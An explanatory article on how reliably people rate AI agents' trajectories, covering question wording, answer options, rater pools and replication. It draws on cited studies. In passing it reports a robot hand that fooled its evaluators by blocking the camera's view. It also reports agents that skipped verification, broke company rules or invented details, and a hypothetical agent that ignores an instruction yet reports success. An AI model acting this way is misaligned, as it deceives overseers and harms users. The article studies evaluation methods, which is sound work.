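# Reliability of human ratings of AI agent behaviour across rater pools and response options

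## What it means to rate how sensibly an agent behaves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. It may search websites, fill in forms, edit files or change records in a company's database, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did in one attempt. Raters are people who judge an agent's behaviour from its trajectories, shown as videos, logs or short summaries. Researchers usually ask raters for pairwise comparisons, as *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) did for agents that browse the open web. The rater sees two attempts at the same task and says which is better on some criterion, which here is how sensibly the agent behaved.

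An agent's trajectory differs from its outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may end its trajectory by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. According to the guide, the same agent also behaves differently from one attempt to the next. A single comparison therefore covers only one attempt by each agent, and many comparisons are needed to judge between two agents.

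### Why people do the judging

A program can check whether a reservation exists, but not whether the agent went about the job sensibly, because that question has no answer key. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, argue that a checker written in advance encodes its author's idea of success, while in open-ended computer work an acceptable result often depends on the person who asked for it. Their company runs an arena where people vote on agents, so they have an interest in the argument, but a case from Anthropic supports it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and by Anthropic's account it served the customer better than the expected solution would have. An airline might well judge an agent that hunts for loopholes differently, and a checker can't determine whose judgment should count.

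Researchers first turned to comparisons for much the same reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the reward function, the formula that normally scores an agent's behaviour. People without special expertise repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers then spent two hours writing their own reward function, which produced a clumsier flip.

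*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. For example, agents had to make a scenic waterfall in the video game Minecraft, or pen animals without disrupting a village. Contractors watched pairs of videos and said which agent had done the task better. In a separate round of comparisons, for a different prize, they said which agent had behaved more like a human.

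Even when a program can check the outcome, one agent may reach it by a better route than another. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 attempts in which coding agents had produced a working fix. It classed 10.7% of them as Lucky Passes, in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. When the eight underlying models were ranked by quality of process instead of pass rate, some moved by as many as five places. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked at airline and shop assistants and found that between 27% and 78% of reported successes included a violation, such as a broken company rule or an invented detail told to the customer. Neither figure comes from human raters. Sahoo and colleagues used a scoring formula with a cut-off they chose, and Cao and colleagues used a language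 model as judge. The exact shares would change with those choices, but it is much harder to dispute that some successful attempts involve poor behaviour.

Human votes show a similar split between final reports and intermediate steps. In an experiment with 17 students and industry researchers, *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) ranked three agents that search the web and write long reports. The agent whose final reports won the most support had the lowest approval for its intermediate steps, about 75% compared with 90% or more for the other two. But its steps appeared on screen as terse, loosely ordered messages, so the low approval may have had more to do with how the steps were displayed than with their quality.

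### An invented example: booking a flight

Later sections also use the following invented example. A user tells two web agents to book the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon on Friday. Agent A buys a non-refundable fare that costs less than any refundable one and reports success. Agent B finds both that fare and a refundable one, stops before paying, and asks whether the user really wants to pay extra for a refundable ticket. A rater reads both trajectories and is asked, "Which agent behaved more sensibly?" Fair-minded people could give any of five answers.

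- **A.** The user has a seat, and for less money than expected. B has left the job unfinished, and the fare may rise before the user replies.
- **B.** A spent the user's money on something the user had ruled out, and the purchase is hard to undo. A question costs a minute.
- **Tie.** The two behaved equally sensibly. A rater may think that A's broken condition and B's needless interruption weigh about the same.
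- **Neither.** Both fell short. The instruction was clear and the refundable fare was on sale, so a sensible agent would have bought it. Someone can hold this view and still think A's mistake the worse of the two, which is why "neither" and "tie" are different answers.
- **Can't tell.** The rater lacks a fact that matters, for instance whether the airline lets customers cancel free of charge within a day. This answer concerns the evidence and leaves open how the agents compare.

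Kovuru and Jannu's design gives judges nearly this set of options: either side, a tie, both unacceptable, or an abstention. They store "both unacceptable" under its own label because it is a judgement of quality. In a forced choice, raters who would have chosen one of the last three options must pick A or B, and readers of the totals can't tell those answers from real preferences.

### Reliability and validity

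Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the extent to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A study can have high reliability but low validity.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a language model read 2,160 customer-service conversations and pass or fail the agent in each. When asked twice about the same conversation, the model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations that human annotators checked, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled. The model passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what material it was given. Im describes one forbidden cancellation that the model passed, in which the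 conversation ended politely.

People make shared mistakes too. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. More evaluators watching from the same angle would probably have approved as well, and their agreement would have reflected the camera position. Caban (2026) writes of such cases in *Measurement Without Validity* that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." The same thing would happen in the flight example if the researchers showed only the last screen of each attempt. Most raters would see a cheap confirmed booking next to an unanswered question and choose A, and so would most raters in a second group.

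Validity is harder to establish for "sensible" than for "grasped the object", because there is no underlying fact to compare the rating with. Part of it can still be checked. If people who chose A change their minds on learning that the fare was non-refundable, they were wrong by their own standards. If they knew and still prefer A, they disagree with B's supporters about what matters, and no further fact about the booking will resolve that disagreement.

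Low agreement can have more than one cause. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare written plans for an agent to repair damage it had done on a computer. Agreement was only a little better than chance on the 130 pairs that two people judged. Li and colleagues conclude that recovery involves trade-offs with "no single correct answer". They may be right, but hurried raters or a vague question would produce the same figure. Anthropic's guide gives nearly the opposite advice for test design, treating ambiguity as noise and defining a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That advice suits checking whether a reservation exists, but applying it to whether B should have asked would exclude the cases people most need to argue about.

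### One answer, one comparison, one ranking

"The result is stable" can refer to one rater's answer, the majority answer on one comparison, or the overall ranking of agents, and one of these can be stable while another changes.

If 60% of a large rater pool would choose B in the flight example and 40% would choose A, two raters picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected if both answered by coin toss. But the majority in a random panel of 25 favours B about 85% of the time, and in a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The majority answer can therefore be very consistent even when individual raters agree little more often than chance. This calculation assumes that raters answer independently, and it doesn't measure validity. If the 60% have misread the log, a larger panel is more likely to produce the same wrong answer.

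A ranking pools comparisons over many tasks, so it can be stable even when raters split on individual comparisons. *Deep Research Comparator* had a handful of people judge each of four fixed questions. On three of them, raters divided evenly between the agent that finished first overall and the one that finished last, and on the fourth they divided 60 to 40. The votes on all 176 questions still clearly separated the two agents. The even splits are rough estimates because so few people judged each fixed question.

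Raters can agree on who performed better while disagreeing about how much better. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports four raters' scores for simulated consultations rather than agent trajectories. Single-rater agreement was moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect), but all four raters scored the AI higher than the humans on every dimension, and this order held when any one rater was removed. The AI's lead varied widely between raters, from 0.64 to 2.34 points.

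The more closely matched agents are, the more votes it takes to rank them. Shah and colleagues had to collect thousands of comparisons before their ranking of Minecraft agents became stable. In Kovuru and Jannu's made-up contest of five agents and 211 votes, the leader keeps first place in 97% of simulated redraws, but the margins of error of neighbouring agents overlap, so the order lower down is much less certain.

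### What the ratings are for

Someone who wants to rank agents needs a stable ranking but can tolerate a lot of disagreement between individual raters. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), for example, members of the public play two browser games that coding agents built for the same task and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the agents' ranking. The voters judge the finished games without seeing how the agents built them. One voter with unusual taste has little effect on the ranking, but a taste that most voters share, such as for flashy graphics, can change the order.

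Developers typically fit a reward model, a program that predicts which of two behaviours people would prefer, and use its predictions to steer the agent. Often only one person has judged each pair of behaviours, as with 1,000 of the 1,130 pairs in Li and colleagues' data. Random errors partly cancel over a large set, and their result supports this. Despite the low agreement, a reward model fitted to these answers picked recovery plans that human evaluators judged to lead to better results than the same agent achieved without it. Mistakes that evaluators share do not cancel, so training pushes the agent towards whatever they wrongly approve, as happened with the robot hand.

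Checking an automated judge requires a dependable human answer on each item, which in a pairwise study means the majority choice on each comparison. Im's human reference also had an answer for each item, but the items were single conversations. Two annotators independently labelled 120 of them, and their labels revealed what the model had missed. A good overall ranking would not have been enough, because a judge can put the agents in the right order and still be wrong about many individual cases. One rater per item is also not enough when opinion is divided. In the 60–40 flight example, a judge that always sides with the majority will contradict a randomly chosen rater 40% of the time, and a developer with only that rater's answer would record an error.

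### Repeating a study

A replication is a repeat of a study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* distinguishes direct replications, which follow the original closely to verify its result, from conceptual ones, which deliberately change important features to see whether the finding generalises. The distinction is not sharp, and *Direct replication*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research methods, notes that the term has no widely agreed technical meaning and recommends describing how a repeat differs from the original study.

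An unchanged replication of a study that rates agents keeps the same trajectories, question, answer options and rater pool, and recruits new participants from that pool. If 60% chose option B the first time and 58% choose it the second time, the result is reliable under those conditions. The replication cannot reveal a mistake that the whole pool makes, because the new participants are likely to make it too.

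An altered replication changes one feature on purpose. Researchers could show the two flight bookings to travel agents instead of paid online workers, ask "Which agent would you rather use?" instead of "Which behaved more sensibly?", or add "neither" to a question that had offered only A and B. If they make all three changes at once and support for B drops to 45%, they will not know which change caused the drop. Having the same two agents attempt the booking again would also be an alteration, since A might buy the right ticket the next time.

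## Choosing the question and what raters are shown

Researchers ask raters several questions about a pair of trajectories, including which agent behaved more sensibly, which was more successful, which seemed more human-like and which the rater prefers. A rater can choose different agents for different questions without contradiction. In the flight example, where agent A bought the non-refundable ticket and agent B stopped to ask, a rater could defend choosing either agent on each question.

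| Question | A reason to answer A | A reason to answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Which was more successful? | The user has a seat on Friday's flight. | A's ticket breaks a condition of the task, and B can still meet it. |
| Which behaved more sensibly? | It didn't interrupt the user over a clear instruction. | It checked before a payment that is hard to undo. |
| Which was more human-like? | People skim fare conditions and miss things. | A human assistant would probably ring before spending more. |
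| Which would you rather use? | "I never cancel trips, and I hate being asked." | "I don't want software guessing with my money." |

An agent's success depends on the outcome, while whether it behaved sensibly depends on the choices it made with the information it had. Human-likeness is how closely the agent resembles people, who often behave foolishly. A rater's preference also depends on their own habits and budget.

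### Different questions about the same agents

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked the same people several questions about the same agents. The 287 participants played a computer game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets for a shared score. Each participant played with two of five agents, rated both on eight statements and chose a favourite, then repeated the procedure with a different number of targets on screen. One agent, called Ignorant, ignored which target its human partner was chasing. The other four gave way to the human in various ways.

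Ratings for "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between the agents, but ratings for "The bot and I were a team" clearly separated Ignorant from the other four. Many participants also wrote that Ignorant was a poor teammate. A study that asked only about intentions would have missed this difference.

Participants' judgements of competence also differed from their preferences. When targets were scarce, they rated Ignorant as competent as an agent called Divide, which kept to the half of the field away from the human, but 76% of those who had played with both preferred Divide. Ignorant's teams had the highest average score in that condition, yet participants chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings. Participants had played alongside the agents and lost targets to them, and raters who only read a log might mind this behaviour less. The study therefore shows that questions about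 competence and preference can get different answers, but not how much the answers would differ for trajectories.

In Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues' *BEDD* (2023), a dataset from the 2022 round of the Minecraft contest, 65 paid online workers made 3,049 comparisons of trajectories shown on video. For each pair they answered two such questions: which player was "better overall" and which "seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)". The players included two human experts, 13 competing programs and a program that acted at random.

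The two questions gave the same result on the broadest contrast, between human experts and programs. The experts came out far ahead overall, and no program beat them on human-likeness. They were so much better at the tasks that raters would have put them first on almost any reasonable question. The paper doesn't report how often a rater's two answers differed on the same pair, which someone choosing between the questions would need to know, but anyone could count this from the raw answers, which are public.

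Even that count would need careful interpretation, because the two answers were not independent. On the forms for the waterfall and house-building tasks, the human-likeness question came immediately before the overall verdict, and the instructions suggested using the specific questions to help decide the overall one. One worker justified an overall choice partly by writing that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The answer options also differed, since workers could choose "N/A" for human-likeness but not for the overall verdict.

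The more specific questions did give different results. A program called GoUp made waterfalls at closer to the human players' rate, but it did much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. *BEDD* also recommends checking answers against the random program, which should score badly on everything except avoiding harm, because an agent that does nothing useful also breaks very little. Similarly, "Which agent did less damage?" would favour B in the flight example only because B had not yet bought anything.

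### One criterion or an overall verdict

When raters give an overall verdict, each decides how much speed, cost, courtesy and caution should count. This is useful for studying how people weigh these qualities, but less useful for finding out why an agent lost a comparison or why two groups of raters disagreed.

The alternative is to name one criterion and tell raters what to leave out. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) did this for customer-service agents in airlines, banking, retail and telecoms. Each comparison used one of three criteria, friendliness, task resolution or clarity of communication, and each had a written definition. The definition of friendliness ends, "Judge the manner, not whether the request was resolved." Raters judging clarity were told to ignore warmth and outcome. For task resolution, a correct refusal counted as resolving the request, but quietly breaking a rule to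 please the customer did not.

The last of these definitions settles a point on which raters might otherwise have disagreed. That helps if the company's policy really is the standard, but a definition can also answer the question for the raters. If researchers studying the flight example define sensible behaviour as "asking before any purchase that is hard to undo", raters will agree that B was more sensible, but their agreement will only show that they read the definition. A safer definition limits what raters consider and leaves the disputed judgement to them: "Consider what each agent knew when it acted. Ignore its tone and anything that happened by luck afterwards."

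Definitions don't guarantee agreement either. Six engineers and researchers, in two panels of three, judged 150 of the customer-service pairs, picking one side of each. All three panel members agreed on 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Two members of the same panel agreed on about 68% of pairs on average. The panels judged different pairs, and one panel was noticeably more consistent than the other, so the remaining disagreement may come from the people, the pairs or the definitions.

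How often raters see a difference also depends on which criterion they are asked to judge. In HUMAINE, a study of chatbot conversations, the share of ties varied with the question.

### Outcome or quality of decision

"Which agent did better?" lets raters judge either the result or the decision, and the two can differ. If the user never needs to cancel the flight, A's purchase turns out well even though A ignored an instruction. B's question turns out badly if the fare jumps while B waits for a reply, but asking may still have been the right decision.

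*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) expresses this distinction in formulas. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains agents on people's choices, so it requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the reward the agent collects during the clip. A rival assumption is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which is the total value the agent loses by making moves worse than the best available.

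In one of their examples, a driving game, the player loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Two hypothetical three-move clips both start five moves from the goal. Car X drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin. Car Y drives straight towards the goal.

- **Partial return.** X scores −3 + 1 = −2 and Y scores −3, so X is ahead by 1.
- **Regret.** The best possible total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. Y is still on course for 45, so its regret is 0. X is now eight moves from the goal and can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 8 = 40, so its regret is 5.

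Both models give the probability of choosing X as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in X's favour. Partial return gives d = 1, so 73% of answers should favour X, while regret gives d = −5, so fewer than 1% should. Using the wrong model in training will therefore lead to a wrong interpretation of raters' answers.

A third model can rank clips differently from regret when chance plays a part. It scores a clip by the rewards collected and how promising the final position is, even if the agent reached that position by luck. In another of the paper's examples, a car enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, one of which has a sheep and a 50-point penalty. If the car takes that risk and gets lucky, its clip can win the comparison under this model but not under regret.

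The researchers then tried to move people towards a chosen model in three ways. Some participants saw the relevant quantities already calculated, some received training, and others were only asked a different question about the two clips. The calculations and the training both brought answers close to the intended model. Rewording the question also moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, participants trained on a model were asked to apply it to a new task. For one of the models, answers on the new task did not match the model, possibly because the procedure had tired participants.

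Wording can therefore change what people judge, but researchers can't rely on a single word such as "sensibly" to make every rater judge the decision. Showing the calculations requires knowing the correct scoring in advance, and nobody knows it for the flight booking. It is simpler to control what raters see. To measure the quality of a decision, researchers can end each record just after the decision so that raters don't see the outcome. To measure success, they should show the final state of the booking as well as the agent's own report of it.

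### Full record or summary

A full record lets raters find things that the researchers missed, but it takes time to read. Chang and colleagues gave their raters both conversations, a list of the agent's tools and the company's policy, because raters can't tell a correct refusal from an unhelpful one without knowing the rules. The telecoms policy alone is 3,715 words long and takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so raters who are paid per comparison have a reason to skip it.

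Raters can read a summary faster than the full record, but whoever writes the summary chooses which facts they see. "A found a fare below the refundable price" and "A bought a ticket the user can't return" are both true, but they point towards different answers. One way to check for this effect is to give a random subset of raters the full record and compare their choices with those of raters who saw the summary. If the choices differ, the summary is influencing the result.

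Recordings can also contain clues that have nothing to do with behaviour. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) compared videos of people and agents moving through a video game. The people had to stop their recordings by hand, so their characters stood still at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of those videos so that raters couldn't recognise the humans by the pause. They also masked the computer's name and paired videos in which the character was heading for the same place.

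### The same question in two surveys

The navigation study also shows that repeating a survey with the same wording can give a different result for the same two agents. Both agents had learned to run to a target in a large 3D game. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as the angle and distance to the target. The hybrid agent received the same numbers plus a coarse image showing how far away nearby surfaces were. Both reached the target reliably, and the researchers expected the hybrid agent to look more human because its information was closer to what a player sees.

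Two online surveys each had 30 participants, all company employees. Every participant watched ten pairs of videos in random order and answered "Which video is more likely to be human?" They had to pick one of the two, explain why and say how certain they were. Four of the ten pairs in each survey compared the hybrid agent with the symbolic one. The other six compared a human player with the hybrid agent in Study 1 and with the symbolic agent in Study 2.

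In Study 1, participants chose the hybrid over the symbolic agent 78% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between participants. In Study 2, they chose it 62% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of 30 gives the standard error, and the average plus or minus two standard errors gives a rough 95% interval.

- **Study 1:** 0.78 ± 0.09, or 0.69 to 0.87.
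- **Study 2:** 0.62 ± 0.11, or 0.51 to 0.73.

Although the intervals overlap slightly, the difference of 0.16 has a rough interval of 0.02 to 0.30, which excludes zero. The researchers compared the two groups by the rank order of their scores and got p = 0.013. A gap this large would be unusual if participants in both surveys were equally likely to choose the hybrid.

Devlin and colleagues suggest that the explanation is anchoring, in which early examples set the standard for later ones, or an effect of exposure. They think differences between the videos are an unlikely explanation, because they matched the clips' characteristics across the surveys. The results fit an exposure effect, since each agent did better against the other in the survey that showed it more often. The hybrid appeared in all ten pairs in Study 1 and four in Study 2, while the symbolic agent appeared in four pairs in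 Study 1 and ten in Study 2.

The design can't establish that, however, because the surveys had different participants and clips as well as different surrounding comparisons. Each survey had ten pairs, and together they used 40 videos, so the four hybrid–symbolic pairs must have used different clips each time. With so few pairs, one unusual clip can change the average a lot. If three pairs had given identical results in both surveys, a 64-point drop on the fourth would account for the entire gap. The intervals above don't include this risk, since they describe how the averages might vary if other employees watched the same clips.

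Randomly assigning people to one of two surveys that share four pairs and differ only in the other six would isolate the effect of the surrounding pairs. Random order allows a further check, because some people see a hybrid–symbolic pair before any other. If the surrounding pairs are the cause, these first answers should not differ between surveys.

When participants compared each agent with a human player, they correctly picked the human over the hybrid 84% of the time and over the symbolic agent 77% of the time (p = 0.046). The symbolic agent therefore passed for human slightly more often, although participants in both surveys favoured the hybrid when they compared the two agents directly. Differences in the participants and clips may explain the reversal, but a researcher who ranked the agents only by comparisons with humans would have put them in the opposite order.

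Asking which of two agents is "more likely to be human" is also odd, because neither was human and the participants had no way to say so.

### What raters took "human" to mean

A follow-up, *Navigates Like Me* by Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), changed the question to "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" The researchers wanted game characters that move convincingly, and did not care whether players could mistake them for characters controlled by people. They recruited 192 online workers, each of whom compared a human player with one of three agents in six pairs of videos. The raters and some of the clips also differed from those in the first study, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the new wording.

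The workers' written reasons are more informative. One worker was thinking of a person in the real world and ruled out a video because anyone who jumped down that far would be badly hurt. Another was thinking of someone playing a video game and judged a character human because it bumped into a wall, as players do when they look away for a moment. Two annotators sorted 53 reasons by which reading they reflected. Eleven clearly referred to playing a video game, two to the real world, and 40 could have been either.

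So even though the question included the words "in the real world", most of the interpretations that could be identified were wrong. The researchers suspect that earlier questions about experience with video games had made workers think of gaming. Workers also read on the video page that they should assume the human was "a competent player" who knew the map, which may have added to this.

The workers' reasons also showed that they interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. Those who were good at spotting the human tended to mention smooth movement as a human trait. Those who were worse at it more often mentioned smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Vote totals for each video would have hidden this disagreement. The word "sensible" could hide a similar disagreement in the flight example, where one rater may see B's question as care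 and another may see it as a failure to follow instructions.

### Trying out a wording

A pilot is a small trial run before the main study. Its first purpose is to find out what raters think the question means, so raters should give a reason for each choice in their own words. Two people can then sort the reasons independently, without knowing which wording each rater saw. If many reasons are about something the researchers meant to exclude, such as an agent's tone, the question needs to be revised.

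Some misreadings of the question will not show up in raters' written reasons. If one rater in ten misunderstands the question, a pilot with 30 raters has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. But only 13 of the 53 reasons in the navigation follow-up showed how the worker had read the question. If each pilot rater gives one reason and the same share are informative, the chance of detecting a misreading is only about 53%. It is therefore worth asking raters directly after the last comparison: "Were you judging how things turned out, or the decisions the agent made?"

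In their navigation study, Milani and colleagues recommend reducing confusion either by describing the situation raters should imagine or by asking both versions of the question so that the contrast is obvious. For the flight example, the two versions might be "Which agent left the user better off?" and "Which agent made better decisions with what it knew?" The order should vary between raters, since the answer to one question may influence the answer to the other.

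Confidence ratings help find unclear pairs, but confident raters can still be wrong. In the customer-service comparisons, agreement was much higher on the 41 pairs where all three raters said they were certain. In the navigation follow-up, however, workers reported the same median uncertainty for two agents, even though they typically identified the human in 83% of pairs with one agent and only 50% with the other.

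The pilot should include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a competent attempt beside one where the agent wanders at random, to catch raters who aren't paying attention or have the scale backwards. It should also test the answer options, particularly any third answer, such as the one about treating everyone equally in surveys on self-driving cars.

To compare two wordings, researchers should assign raters to them at random and keep the pairs, the surrounding comparisons and the answer options the same. With 30 raters per wording, the difference on a single pair is uncertain by about 25 percentage points in either direction. A pilot of that size can reveal a misunderstanding but can't show that two wordings are equivalent. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% on one pair would take nearly 400 raters per wording.

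## Choosing who rates

Two studies that use the same trajectories and wording can still get different results because different people answered. In the flight example, a travel agent may know that the airline allows free cancellation within a day, and so consider agent A's purchase a smaller mistake. A frequent traveller may find B's question more annoying than someone who books one holiday a year would. The right rater pool depends on whose judgement the study is meant to measure.

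### Four kinds of rater

Paid online workers are a common choice because they are quick to recruit. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, got usable data from nearly 200 people on each of three crowdsourcing sites within two days. On such sites, which include Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, members choose from a list of studies. Online panels approach their members about a particular study. Panels have larger and more varied memberships, but they often limit studies to about 20 minutes. That is too short if raters need a quarter of an hour just to read a company's policy, as in the customer-service comparisons. A panel company may also use several suppliers for one study and different ones for the next, so a replication through the same company may not get the same rater pool.

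Experts can notice errors that other raters would miss, such as a fare rule that the agent misread. They suit studies of whether an agent met a professional standard. But they are scarce and expensive, and they may disagree with their profession's customers about what behaviour is sensible.

The agent's own users know what they meant by a request and have to live with the result, so they are the best judges of whether B's question was welcome. But people who disliked the agent and stopped using it no longer vote. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow make a similar criticism of Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous visitors compare chatbots, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). They work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants, but the objection applies to any arena whose voters select themselves. Users also tend to judge only their own tasks, so there is usually no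 second opinion on the same trajectory.

To support a claim about what the public thinks, researchers need a population sample, which they draw at random from a list of the whole population. Random selection also keeps out people who sign up for survey after survey and answer carelessly for the money, according to the Pew Research Center study *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). Random samples are expensive, and many people in them may never have used an agent.

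A cheaper substitute is to recruit online and give extra weight to groups that the sample underrepresents compared with the census. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but not for how older people who do online tasks differ from others their age. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which older MTurk workers did better on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency than older adults from a conventional sample.

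### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures how much the choice between experts and crowdworkers matters. Its data concern chatbot answers, so the effect's size may differ for agent trajectories. The larger of its two datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

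Each pool had only two people, so it often had no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. The share of comparisons on which the pools chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits within a pool. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

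The experts and crowdworkers gave different answers on 23.6% of those comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie. The figures were similar in the second dataset, MT-Bench, where the two pools gave different answers on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Those pools were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, so MT-Bench isn't evidence about crowdworkers.

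The difference between pools may not explain all of this disagreement. Suppose all four raters came from a single pool in which 80% prefer the first answer and 20% the second. Two raters would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the two raters in each pair would agree with each other on 0.68², or 46%, of comparisons. The pairs would be unanimous for opposite answers on 2 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 5%, of comparisons. Opposite winners would therefore make up about 11% of the comparisons that Jha's method keeps, more than the 9.2% in MultiPref.

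To separate the two effects, researchers need at least four raters from the same pool on each comparison, to see how often two pairs from that pool disagree. But for someone relying on the answer to a single comparison, the cause matters less than the fact that other raters might well have answered differently.

### Why an unchanged ranking reassures little

Despite these disagreements, the two pools in each dataset ranked the six models in the same order. Jha argues that this agreement is only weak evidence that rankings don't depend on the pool, because it partly reflects how far apart the models were.

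A model's win rate is roughly the share of its comparisons that it wins. Replacing experts with crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two adjacent models in the ranking swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these differences are normally distributed, the chance of a swap is Φ(−gap/2.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping.

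Jha then asked what would happen if more models shared the same range of win rates. The third column below shows the formula's result for each gap.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two given neighbours swap | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

With ten models there are nine pairs of neighbours, and the chance that none of them swaps is only about one in seven.

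The extrapolation assumes that models are evenly spread, that changing the rater pool affects each model independently, and that the changes are roughly normally distributed and as large as they were for these six models. Jha points out that models in real rankings cluster more tightly, which would make swaps more likely. But models with a similar style may gain or lose together when the pool changes, which would make swaps between them less likely.

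Jha's check on the extrapolation is also weaker than it looks. When Jha resampled the real comparisons, at least one model changed place 28% of the time, which matches the formula's result for six evenly spaced models. But the real models were unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. If swaps are treated as independent, the formula gives roughly 60% for those gaps. The match may therefore be a coincidence, and the exact probabilities deserve little weight.

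The general argument doesn't depend on them, because adding models to the same range makes the gaps smaller and so easier to reverse. In the last column, a swap between the fifteenth and sixteenth models counts as much as one at the top, so a high probability there doesn't mean that first place is in doubt.

### Automated judges lean towards the crowd

The choice of pool also changes how accurate an automated judge appears. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons, showing each model the two answers in both orders. On comparisons where a model gave the same verdict both times, it matched the crowd majority more often than the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. One model agreed with the crowd 54% of the time and with the experts 47% of the time. When Jha included all comparisons, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3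 points, and for two of the three models the margin of error extended to zero.

The cause is unknown. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on the preferences of paid crowdworkers, but could not test this without information about the models' training data. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports how often a judge agrees with humans should identify which group of people it was compared with.

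### Differences within one pool

Raters from a single website can also differ systematically from one another. HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific and divided them into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two chatbots at once for at least three turns, and then answered five comparison questions, with a tie allowed on each. The 28 models, from 2025, are no longer current, but the differences between rater groups are still informative.

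On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Chance alone would produce some movement, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

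These figures may overstate how much age affects people's preferences. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked about different things and seen the models do different tasks. A study that shows every rater the same trajectories avoids this problem.

How often participants called a tie depended far more on the question than on their age. They called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when they chose an overall winner. The share of ties rose only from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe or that ordinary conversations give people little to judge safety by. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information. Participants could not answer "can't tell", so some may have chosen a tie instead. Raters of agents would face the same problem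 if they were asked to compare safety in trajectories where neither agent had an opportunity to do harm.

### Careless raters and recruitment platforms

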